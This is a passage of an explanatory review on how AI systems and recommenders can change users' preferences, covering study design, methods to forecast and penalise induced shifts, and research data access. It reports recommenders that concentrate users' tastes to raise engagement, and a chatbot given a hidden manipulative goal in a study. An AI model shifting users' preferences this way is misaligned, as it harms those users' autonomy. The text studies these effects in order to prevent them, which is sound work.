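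*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reproduced the artefact in a computer simulation in which every preference stayed fixed. The artefact was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, as the theory of self-justification also predicts. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be repaired for a particular case. The error does not affect Chen and Risen's experiment, in which the prints moved in the students' rankings before the students chose.

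Choosing does seem to change some preferences. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had removed the artefact. Across 2,191 participants, the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations. One way to remove the artefact is to prevent people's existing preferences from guiding the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants chose blindly between holiday destinations, and their ratings of the destinations still changed afterwards.

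In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) found no effect of earlier choices on people's preferences between lotteries with real money. They randomly paired a target lottery with one that was obviously better or obviously worse, so whether people accepted the target did not depend on their tastes. When later choosing between the target and a new lottery, people who had accepted the target picked it about as often as those who had rejected it. A preference between an AI and a friend as confidant is probably vaguer than a preference between sums of money, so it may be easier to change.

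The artefact can affect any study that sorts people by how they responded to an AI. For instance, a streaming service might find that listeners who accepted its ambient recommendations later rated ambient music more highly than listeners who skipped them. The recommendations may have changed their taste, but those listeners may also have liked ambient music more to begin with. The service could avoid the problem by offering ambient tracks to a random group of listeners and comparing that whole group, including those who skipped the tracks, with everyone else.

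### Designing a study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a month with a companion app like Ruth's makes people prefer confiding in an AI to confiding in a friend. They first have to decide what would count as a change. They should ask participants to compare the two options, because a rating of the app alone could rise while friends remained the first choice. They could also offer each participant half an hour with the AI or a paid lunch with a friend, and record which she takes. They should publish the main question and the planned analysis before collecting data, so that they can't later select whichever of twenty measures happened to change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also had a journal evaluate their design before they ran the experiment.

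The researchers then ask the main question several times before anyone receives the app, perhaps three times in two weeks, to see how noisy the answers are and whether they are already changing. To find out whether the questions affect people, they can randomly choose a quarter of the participants to skip these early surveys. If the app seems to have a much larger effect on people who answered them, the surveys probably contributed to that effect.

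Next, a computer randomly decides who receives the app. Otherwise, people who already wanted an AI confidant would be more likely to use it. The researchers should analyze everyone in the group to which the computer assigned them, including people who hardly opened the app, or the selection problem returns. They should also keep surveying people who stop using the app, because dropouts may bias the results, as they may have done in the 28-day ChatGPT trial.

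The control group determines what a study can attribute to AI. If the control group receives nothing, the study measures the effect of the whole experience, including spending time each day on one's problems. If the control group writes in a diary for the same amount of time, the study isolates the effect of getting a reply. If it exchanges messages with a human volunteer, the study measures what an AI adds or removes compared with a person. A control group that uses the same AI for recipes and spreadsheets would show whether personal conversation matters more than familiarity with the product. Different purposes require different control groups, so a headline saying that AI changed preferences should specify the comparison.

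A difference between the groups may still come from beliefs or options. People who used the app may have learned that it gives better advice than they expected, or their friends may have stopped calling. The researchers can ask about both. Before the final survey, they can also give both groups the same accurate information about the app's advice and ask people to suppose that a friend and the AI are equally available. If the difference then disappears, the app probably changed what people knew or could do more than what they fundamentally wanted. Comparing only people who hold the same beliefs at the end is less reliable, because the app may already have affected those beliefs and the people who match may differ in other ways.

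The study should continue after people lose access to the app, because a survey on the last day cannot distinguish a lasting preference from the effect of a recent conversation. The researchers might repeat the survey one month and six months later, with neither group using the app in the meantime. If people who had the app return to their old preference while the control group stays the same, the change was real but temporary. If they keep using the app, the follow-up measures the effect of that continued use as well as the effect of the original month.

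Participants can also influence each other. A user may recommend the app to her sister in the control group, or see less of a friend in that group, who then looks for company elsewhere. In both cases the app has affected the control group, so comparing the two groups mismeasures its effect. The researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole families, workplaces or towns to the same condition. A recommender system may also use one group's clicks to change what it shows the other. To prevent this, the company would have to train a separate copy of the system for each group.

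### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want a study that has 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. If the AI has no effect, such a study has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting one by accident. If the effect is as large as the researchers assumed, it has a four-in-five chance of detecting it. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

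n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in the two groups who prefer the AI. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If the researchers expect 25 per cent in the control group and 35 per cent in the app group, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.01, or about 326 people per group. To detect a rise to only 30 per cent, they need about 1,247. Halving the difference makes the study almost four times as large.

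These figures assume perfect answers, no dropouts and participants who do not influence one another. The table shows how the requirement grows when one of these assumptions fails.

| What the researchers expect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 25% against 35% | 326 |
| 25% against 30% | 1,247 |
| 25% against 35%, but people misreport 10% of answers | 546 |
| 25% against 35%, but 40% drop out | 544 at the start |
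| 25% against 35%, with groups of 20 colleagues assigned together | 636 |

Misreporting shrinks the difference between the two groups. True shares of 25 and 35 per cent become reported shares of 30 and 38 per cent, so the researchers have to detect a difference of 8 points instead of 10. The last row assumes a slight correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' answers, so each additional colleague adds less information than a stranger would. Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost when participants drop out, but it doesn't remove the bias if people left because they disliked the app.

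A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none. With 100 people in each group, the researchers would probably miss a rise from 25 to 35 per cent. These sample sizes also apply only to the average effect across all participants. If the app strongly affects a few lonely people, one in twenty of the participants, and nobody else, the overall share will rise by at most 5 points, and a study with 326 people per group will probably miss it.

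### Other kinds of evidence

Researchers outside a company can seldom decide who uses its product for a month, and a company that can may not want to publish the result. Outside researchers can use four other methods, but each leaves out something a full trial would measure.

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field experiment | Randomly change a feature for some users of a real service | Whether the feature changed what people did | Whether their ranking changed, unless a survey asks |
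| Withdrawal study | Ask or pay people to stop using the system | Which effects fade without it | Effects that remain after people stop |
| Audit with artificial accounts | Run accounts that follow a script and record what the system offers | Whether the system treats different behaviour differently | Any effect on a person |
| Log analysis | Study records of ordinary use | Rare events and gradual changes among many people | What would have happened without the system |

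A field experiment that a company runs on its own users measures behaviour in ordinary life and can include far more people than a laboratory experiment. But most users in the control group will already have used the product for years. If the product changed their preferences in the first few months, an experiment that alters one feature will not detect that earlier change.

Withdrawal studies have a similar weakness, which may explain why turning off X's algorithmic feed had little political effect. If people's old preferences return when they stop using a system, as Mr. B.'s did whenever his brain stimulators switched off, the system was probably sustaining the new ones. If the new preferences remain, the system may have changed people permanently or may never have affected them. Researchers cannot tell which happened unless they know what people preferred before they first used the system.

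Researchers can audit a service with accounts run by scripts, which have no tastes that could change. For example, a researcher could have two accounts play the same jazz albums, let one also finish every ambient track the service queues, and count how much ambient music each receives after eight weeks. Any difference would come from the service. But because scripts have no tastes, the audit can show only that a service offers increasingly extreme or repetitive material, not that anyone comes to want it. Real users might skip the material, and the scripts may click in ways that no person would.

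Logs can cover millions of people over several years, so they are the best source for studying rare harms and slow trends. The analysis of Claude conversations found patterns in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which an ordinary trial would have missed. But logs usually don't record why people acted, what they did elsewhere or what they would have chosen from different options. If a music service's users listen to more ambient music each year, their taste may have changed, but so may the catalogue or the mix of subscribers.

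The methods are more useful together. An audit might show that a service queues more ambient music for people who let it play, and a field experiment might show that randomly adding ambient tracks makes listeners search for more of them. Logs could then show how many listeners get extra ambient music from the service. Researchers would still have to survey the people in the field experiment to learn whether they now rank ambient music above jazz.

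### Whether the system learned or the user changed

A system that personalises what it offers can get better at predicting a user's choices for several reasons. Suppose the streaming service correctly predicted 60 per cent of the jazz listener's choices in her first month and predicts 80 per cent of them in her eighth. The recommender may have learned more about her tastes. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* lists two other explanations: the user has changed or learned something herself, or the system has taught her to behave in a way that improves its score. Any of the three could produce the same rise in accuracy, and Ashton and Franklin conclude that it becomes impossible to know whether a system serves its users well or has altered them so that it appears to.

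The usual data can't distinguish between these explanations because the system helped produce that data. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a recommender that shows popular items to more people, making those items more popular still. Engineers then train and test the recommender on the resulting data. The jazz listener can't show that she would still choose jazz if the service has stopped offering it. Repeated exposure can make people like things more, so playing her the same ambient track to test her taste may also change it.

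A company that can run experiments may be able to tell whether a listener's preferences changed or its recommender just got better at predicting them. It could fill a few places in her queue with randomly chosen tracks, keep her responses to them out of the training data, and save a copy of the recommender from her first month. If the current version predicts her early responses to random tracks better than the old version did, it has learned something that was already true of her. If it beats the old version only on her recent responses, she has probably changed. If even the old version predicts her recent responses better than her early ones, she has become more predictable.

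The test would still not show what changed her preference. She might have started a job that calls for quiet music, or made friends who love it. The company would also need a group of similar listeners who received an unpersonalised selection over the same eight months. If they moved towards ambient music as much as the listeners with personalised selections did, personalisation was probably not the reason.

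Even then, the result would be more reliable for a group than for one person. If one track in twenty is random, a listener who plays 1,000 tracks hears only about 50 random ones. If she finishes half of them, the margin of error on her completion rate is about 14 percentage points either way, and it would be wider for jazz or ambient alone. Averaging over thousands of listeners would reveal a much smaller shift, but the company could not tell this woman with confidence that its recommender had changed her taste.

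## Predicting and limiting preference shifts before release

An experiment can't show that a recommender changes people's preferences until it has already changed some people's, so a company might prefer to find out before release. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, and to train it to change them less.

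### From past choices to future preferences

The method starts by assuming how preferences produce choices. It represents a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item's features as another list, x. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives x·u, the value she gets from the item. The probability that she picks it is proportional to

(share of such items in the list she sees) × e^(β x·u)

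where β measures how consistently she follows her preferences. Suppose a list is half jazz and half ambient music, and the listener values jazz at 0.8 and ambient music at 0.2. She picks jazz 65 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 92 per cent of the time if β is 4. The method needs some assumption of this kind because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, choices alone fit too many accounts of what a person wants.

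The company then trains a neural network on records of what its past recommenders showed users and what those users picked. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and the choice rule uses that estimate to predict her next pick. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the records, so nobody has to observe a preference directly.

To try out a new recommender, the company runs it on simulated users. The recommender produces a list, and the program samples a choice from the network's prediction, adds it to the user's history and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how the recommender would change people's preferences. Because the old recommender may already have changed existing users, Carroll and colleagues also trained networks to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and to simulate her history from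 that starting point under a different recommender. These estimates were somewhat less accurate.

### Two standards for a safe shift

A forecast does not show whether the predicted change is acceptable. The method avoids defining bad changes. Instead, the designer names a few courses of development that seem fairly safe, called "safe shifts", and treats departures from them as suspect. The distance from a safe shift is

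D = Σ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

where xₜ is the item the person picks at step t, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. If the listener values an ambient track at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.2 under the safe shift, the track adds 0.7 to the distance.

One way to judge whether a preference shift is safe is to compare it with the person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this standard very crude because it treats every change as a departure from what is safe. If a friend taught a listener to love ambient music, the standard would still penalise a recommender for playing it to her, which could lock her into her earlier tastes.

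The other reference is the preferences she would have formed under random recommendations, which the paper calls "natural preference shifts". Ideally, the reference would be the preferences of a person who knows about all the available content and fully controls how her tastes develop. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the paper approximates her situation with a random recommender, which at least has no strategy.

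But random recommendations also influence people. A recommender that chose at random between Bob's two options would show him conspiracy content half the time, so his "natural" preferences would be those of a conspiracy theorist half the time. The baseline also depends on the catalogue. If two thirds of a service's videos are clickbait, two thirds of its random recommendations will be too. And people without a recommender find videos by searching or asking their friends, not by choosing at random.

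Companies also have little data on what random recommendations do over time. *When Category Means Move* (2026) analysed logs from a video platform that had inserted random videos into users' lists, which produced nearly 894,000 records from about 27,000 people. Because these people still saw their ordinary recommendations, the logs show how they respond to a random video, but not how their tastes would change after months of a random feed.

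Carroll and colleagues train a recommender by scoring each pick under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences and adding the three scores. This combines three of the eight objectives in Carroll's later comparison: real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. Suppose Bob's natural preferences are those he would have with no system at all. Each exposure after the first then scores 100 under the converted Bob's preferences and −100 under each of the other two, for a total of −100, while doing nothing scores 30. The penalty from the initial and natural preferences therefore protects him from being converted. But if the converted Bob valued the content at 250, each later exposure would score 50, and converting him would score higher than doing nothing over eighteen steps or more. Since Diana's rewards are identical to Bob's, the penalty would also stop her trainer from nudging her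 to exercise.

### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could compare with the network's estimates. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, and an item was most valuable to a user when its direction matched her preferences. Users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 degrees chose rather erratically (β = 1), while those with preferences near 270 degrees chose consistently (β = 4) and therefore got more value from what they saw. All users' preferences changed according to a version of Bernheim and colleagues' model of chosen preferences, moving towards whatever would suit the feed they expected.

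The records consisted of 10,000 trajectories, each covering ten recommendations to one user. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of these and checked it on the rest. They then compared recommenders that looked only one step ahead with ones that used reinforcement learning over a long horizon. Each figure below is an average over 1,000 trajectories.

| Recommender | Engagement (actual preferences) | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Combined |
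|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one region of the circle. Random recommendations would have moved those preferences towards the opposite region. Users ended up picking items that were worth almost nothing under their initial preferences and that they would have mildly disliked under their natural preferences. The short-sighted recommender had the same effect, but weaker.

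The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large. The penalised recommender was trained to increase the combined score, so the higher score is not independent evidence that users were better off.

The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users, which is like a company releasing an untested system to the public. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained recommenders on the network's imitation of those users, then tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Such an overestimate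 is dangerous because it makes a manipulative system look safer than it is.

The users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the results don't show how often real recommenders have this incentive or whether the method would work on people. The records were also unusually helpful, since about two fifths of the lists had the same even mix of content as the random recommender's. A real service's logs mostly contain what earlier recommenders expected people to click. The network still worked well with a slightly wrong choice rule, but did worse as the rule became less accurate.

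### Leaving preferences out of the score

A penalty is meant to outweigh a recommender's incentive to change its users, but it leaves that incentive in place. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove the incentive in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of a system's environment, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers would struggle to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A recommender can earn reward directly, by playing a song the listener already likes, or through the delicate part, by giving the listener tastes that are easier to serve. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effect.

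During training, the designer scores each action as though the person's preferences had developed under some default, regardless of how the action actually changed them. Suppose a streaming service's recommender could get a listener to finish 600 of every 1,000 tracks by playing jazz, or 830 by first getting her used to ambient music. With her original taste, she would finish only one ambient track in five. If the designer holds that taste fixed when scoring, the ambient plan earns 200 and jazz earns 600, so training favours jazz.

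Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The designer can simulate the person's preferences under a recommender the designer trusts, apply a rule for how such preferences usually develop, or hold them fixed. The first is the most principled but requires a good simulation of the whole system.

In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path, and the objective gives it no reason to pull them out. A recommender trained this way would likewise exploit a taste that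 it had created by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the three defaults in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation. All three slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. The drift still continued, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommender more accurate and so more repetitive.

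Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition the paper calls stability. This condition might fail if the articles that most interest someone with a certain outlook also radicalise her. The approach also requires a causal model, and designers cannot estimate the necessary multi-step effects from experiments without further assumptions. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. In the simulation, the researchers protected users' preferences but let the recommender build users' loyalty, which a critic of habit-forming apps might also want to protect.

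### Capping the change

Neither method guarantees that preferences will stay within a given limit. Kanwal and Tran's constraint of bounded influence sets one directly. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

θₜ is her preferences at step t, E is the average over what might happen, and d measures the distance between the two averages. B is the limit on the total distance over time, and δ_max is the largest distance allowed at any one step.

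Suppose the listener's preference for ambient music would stay at 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the baseline. The budget is 0.60 and the largest permitted gap is 0.15. The table shows her preference under two recommenders.

| Recommender | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum of gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Fails, because the gap in month 4 is 0.20 |
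| Sudden | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Passes |

Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls only the size of the gap. The sudden recommender moves her preference by 0.15 in one month and passes, while the gradual one never moves it by more than 0.05 in a month and fails. To limit speed, the formula would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next. The budget is also flawed because it counts a lasting change again every month. If the sudden recommender merely left her preference at 0.35, it would exceed the budget in month five.

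### Education, therapy and who sets the limit

A cap on the size of preference changes treats good and bad changes alike, which is a problem for products meant to change people. Suppose a pupil's liking for mathematics would be 0.2 without any teaching, 0.5 with a human tutor and 0.7 with an AI tutor, and the cap is 0.3. The AI tutor fails if the baseline is no teaching and passes if the baseline is the human tutor. But with the human baseline, an AI tutor that put pupils off mathematics would also pass, as long as human tutors did so nearly as much.

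A client who asks a therapy chatbot to help him stop despising himself wants a large change. A single cap on preference change loose enough to allow this would also allow the chatbot to make him dependent on it. A developer could instead set separate limits, so that the client could lift the cap on changes in his self-criticism while keeping a strict one on changes in his attachment to the chatbot. The developer would have to measure the two separately, and they may not change independently.

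Kanwal and Tran say that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, but they don't say how large the limits should be or who should set them. A company has a commercial reason to choose generous limits. A regulator has less of a conflict of interest but cannot know how much change each person would welcome.

Users could also set their own limits. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person who clicks less as her opinion approaches the edge of a range she has chosen. In the model, someone who keeps clicking regardless ends up at a weighted average of her original opinion and the recommended content. If her original opinion is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, the content is at 1 and her original opinion has a weight of 0.7, she ends up at 0.3. If she tolerates a drift of only 0.1, she ends up at most 0.1 from where she began.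 In a related model, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), the cautious user eventually stops clicking, which suits people who value keeping their opinion more than they value the content.

Both models assume that people know their original opinion and how far they have moved from it. But when researchers re-ranked X users' feeds, most of those users said they noticed no effect on their experience. A user would probably need the service to measure how far her opinion had moved and tell her, so she would still depend on the company.

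### Tests with language models and real people

As of late 2026, it appears that no one has published an experiment that trains a recommender or language model with a penalty or cap on preference shifts and then measures the effect on real people. The closest studies test parts of this process. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) starts a simulation from real film data and lets users' interests change in response to recommendations. Its recommenders did better than the alternatives at getting clicks while limiting harmful content. However, the recommenders restricted what users consumed, so a shift from one harmless taste to another would not have counted against them.

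Developers can already train chatbots with simulated users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that assess an assistant's replies turn by turn, so that it can improve before it talks to real people. In one version, the simulator's assessment is the training reward, which an assistant could in principle raise by making users easier to satisfy as well as by giving better replies. The paper evaluates the trained assistants by how well their replies meet a benchmark's checklist, which would not reveal such a shift. A developer could add a penalty for predicted preference shifts, but the accuracy of those predictions would depend on how realistic the simulated users were. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that conversations with two common kinds of simulated user lasted 7.4 and 8.6 turns on average, compared with 4.3 for real people.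 Predictions based on these longer conversations could be badly wrong about how much a chatbot would influence a real person.

Google DeepMind has tested a chatbot's influence on real people but did not train the model to reduce it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, some to a model with only the hidden goal, and others read one-sided information cards. In conversations about public policy, the first model used techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its replies and the second in 8.8 per cent, but the two did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views. A developer who only counted manipulative replies would therefore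 have misjudged the models' effect on those views. Simulated conversations also contained more manipulation than real ones.

The health part of the study came closest to measuring preferences. Participants rated their preference between two invented food supplements before and after the conversation or the cards. The model with manipulative instructions reversed people's preferences more often than the cards did. The model with only the hidden goal did not reverse them more often than the cards, and it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference that people already had. Results in India mostly differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

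A test with real people can still miss a shift if researchers ask the wrong question or ask at the wrong time. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants' value priorities had shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations straight after a conversation, but the shift was almost zero by the next task. Their opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities had moved, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the change.

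## The case for research across disciplines

A developer who wants to test a chatbot for preference shifts needs to know how the system behaves, how to ask people what they want, and which shifts to prevent. Few researchers have training in more than one of these. In 2022, Franklin and colleagues proposed that several disciplines study preference change together, and called the joint effort Preference Science.

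The argument starts from a common defence of nudging by the people who design nudges, that they only influence behaviour and leave everyone free to choose something else. This defence does not cover changes in what people want. People often come to prefer what they have got used to doing, so a nudge may also change the wants that guide their later choices. Companies defend personalisation in a similar way, as a means of learning what their customers like.

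Each discipline also has a concept of preference suited to its methods. Economists study choices, psychologists also study judgements of liking, and engineers use any data that help predict clicks. Franklin and colleagues argue that each concept captures something important about preferences, and that a science of how preferences change would benefit from combining the fields' knowledge. In their view, society also needs legal and ethical frameworks that distinguish acceptable preference change from abuse. Such frameworks depend on measurement, because a regulator cannot enforce limits on changes that nobody can detect, and on moral argument to decide which changes are acceptable.

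They call for experiments with preference as the main outcome, in which researchers vary the other parts of their causal framework and predict the effect on preferences. They also recommend simulations with realistic assumptions about how preferences change. They want the ethics of manipulation to be a core part of computer engineers' education.

### One question divided among six fields

Suppose a regulator asks whether Ruth's companion app has illegitimately changed what its users want. Each field could answer part of the question.

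| Field | What it contributes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Experiments, and measures of liking, wanting and attachment | What training rewarded the app for doing |
| Economics | Estimates of cause and effect from real choices, and models of welfare | How a conversation produces a new want |
| Computer science | Knowledge of the app's objective, its logs, and simulations of alternatives | Whether a logged response shows what the user prefers |
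| Philosophy | Standards for legitimate change | How often its imagined cases occur |
| Law | Duties, rules of evidence and remedies | Gradual changes without an identifiable decision or injury |
| Marketing research | Knowledge of how companies build habits and loyalty | Whether customers are better off for wanting the product |

The regulator needs a definition of "illegitimately" before anyone collects data. A philosopher might suggest Ammann's standard, which says that users should be able to notice a change and stop it while they still judge by their earlier preferences. A psychologist could turn this into survey questions, such as whether users can say after a month how their evenings have changed. Engineers could build one version of the app that pleads with users when they say goodnight and one that doesn't. An economist could assign users to the versions at random and compare their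 later choices. Marketing researchers know how companies test messages that discourage customers from leaving, so they could tell the regulator's lawyers which internal records to demand.

The philosopher might also have to revise the definition in light of the results. If people rarely notice when a new friend changes their tastes, then under the proposed standard the friend's influence would be as objectionable as the app's.

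Kanwal and Tran's model separates the actions an AI system learns from the "interaction structure", meaning the framing, layout and prompts that designers and institutions choose. This distinction would help the lawyers tell a possible failure of supervision, such as the app learning to plead during training, from a deliberate choice, such as a product manager scheduling a sad notification for 11 p.m. An experiment that changed the learned actions and the interaction structure at the same time could not show which of them affected users.

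Kanwal and Tran also collect findings that researchers working in a single field could easily miss. Adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older adults care more about emotionally meaningful relationships, so a trial with middle-aged volunteers may not predict how the app affects a teenager. Economists have long known that people plan to be patient but then take the immediate reward. A programmer who saw from the logs that Ruth opened the app every midnight might conclude that her preferences had changed, when she had actually given in to the same temptation each night.

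Franklin and colleagues don't name sociology in their list of fields, though they say the list is incomplete. Kanwal and Tran include it because beliefs and desires spread through imitation and social norms. A trial that assigns an AI friend app to unconnected individuals cannot show what happens in a school where most pupils have an AI friend and it seems odd not to have one.

### Whether this should be a new field

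Franklin and colleagues define preference so widely that one laboratory could report a preference change after measuring a craving and another after measuring a ranking, and the results would not be comparable. Such a definition can still mark out what the field should study, much as "health" does for medicine, if researchers state exactly what they measured. Kanwal and Tran suggest a way to do this by dividing preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Researchers could then report that an app increased users' craving for conversation but left their commitment to their friends unchanged.

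A sceptic could also say that the field already exists. Franklin and colleagues base much of their framework on COM-B, a standard model in behavioural science in which any behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Persuasion researchers have for decades studied how people change their minds. Most of the best experiments on AI and preferences come from them or from psychologists and economists who never used the name Preference Science.

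Behavioural science and persuasion research overlap a lot with the study of preference change, but they usually measure something other than preferences. A behavioural scientist may count an anti-smoking campaign as a success if people smoke less, even if they still want cigarettes. Persuasion experiments mostly measure whether people agree with a statement, and seldom measure what people want most or what they want a year later. This is a good reason to develop shared measures and run longer studies, but a weaker reason to create new departments or journals.

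### Whether the findings would help manipulators

Research on preference change is dual-use, meaning that people could use it to do harm as well as to prevent it. For example, Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. A company could use that finding to protect undecided users or to target them.

Carroll and colleagues reply that most systems used with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone models the effect. They compare ignoring the problem to "fairness through unawareness", the discredited idea that a lender avoids racial discrimination by deleting race from its data, even though postcodes can reveal much the same information. They also argue that deliberate influence is already easy, because a developer can reward a system for producing the desired change. Advertisers, political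 campaigns and government nudge units already influence people without their formalism. Building a system that avoids unwanted influence is much harder, and they think research can help most with that.

This reply works well for a mathematical framework like theirs, but less well for detailed experimental results. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI found the approximate level of sociability that produced the most attachment, which a company could copy. The earlier method for penalising preference shifts relies on a forecast of how a recommender will change its users. A developer could reverse the sign of the penalty and use the same forecast to change users as much as possible.

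Large companies can discover such findings by testing their own products, so secrecy would keep them only from regulators, users and smaller manipulators. A reasonable compromise is to publish the measurements and the safeguards but restrict access to models trained to persuade and to any tool that identifies the most susceptible people.

### How researchers get companies' data

Companies know what their systems showed each user, and they can change a product for millions of people overnight. Outsiders have lost some of their access to platform data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. A British taskforce spent a year on the problem and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener,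 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a company directly for data that anyone can see on its service, such as public posts. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, but they don't have to work at a university.

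Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documents as examples. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure, which has been open since 29 October 2025:

1. Researchers at a recognised research organisation apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. They must show that their project concerns a "systemic risk" in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce one.
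2. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to send the company a formal request. This is usually the Irish regulator. It has 80 working days, though it can extend the deadline.
3. The company provides the data or asks for changes to the request. Commercial sensitivity can justify stricter security, but not an automatic refusal.
4. The researchers receive a copy of the data or analyse it in a secure environment, and publish their results free of charge.

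The procedure has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). An official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Four months later, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that regulators had still approved no applications, according to conference notes by Bruns (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

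Earlier that September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for data, so Weller's account is probably right.

Preference change is not on the Act's list of systemic risks. The list includes harm to mental well-being, minors, public health and elections, so researchers could ask for data on whether a feed makes teenagers withdraw from their friends. They would have more trouble justifying a study of whether a service had changed an adult's taste in music. A companion app with fewer than 45 million EU users would normally fall outside Article 40.

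Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot. It classified ChatGPT as a search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the duties to apply from January 2027, but say it is unclear how far those duties extend to ordinary chat. They suggest that chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This matters for preference research because people confide in ChatGPT through chat.

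Even full access would not let outsiders run experiments on a company's users. The closest substitute would be records of the company's own A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a feature. According to Bruns's notes, researchers asked for these records when the EU was designing the procedure. Companies must list their available data in catalogues, but Weller also described these catalogues as superficial, so researchers may have to guess which tests took place.

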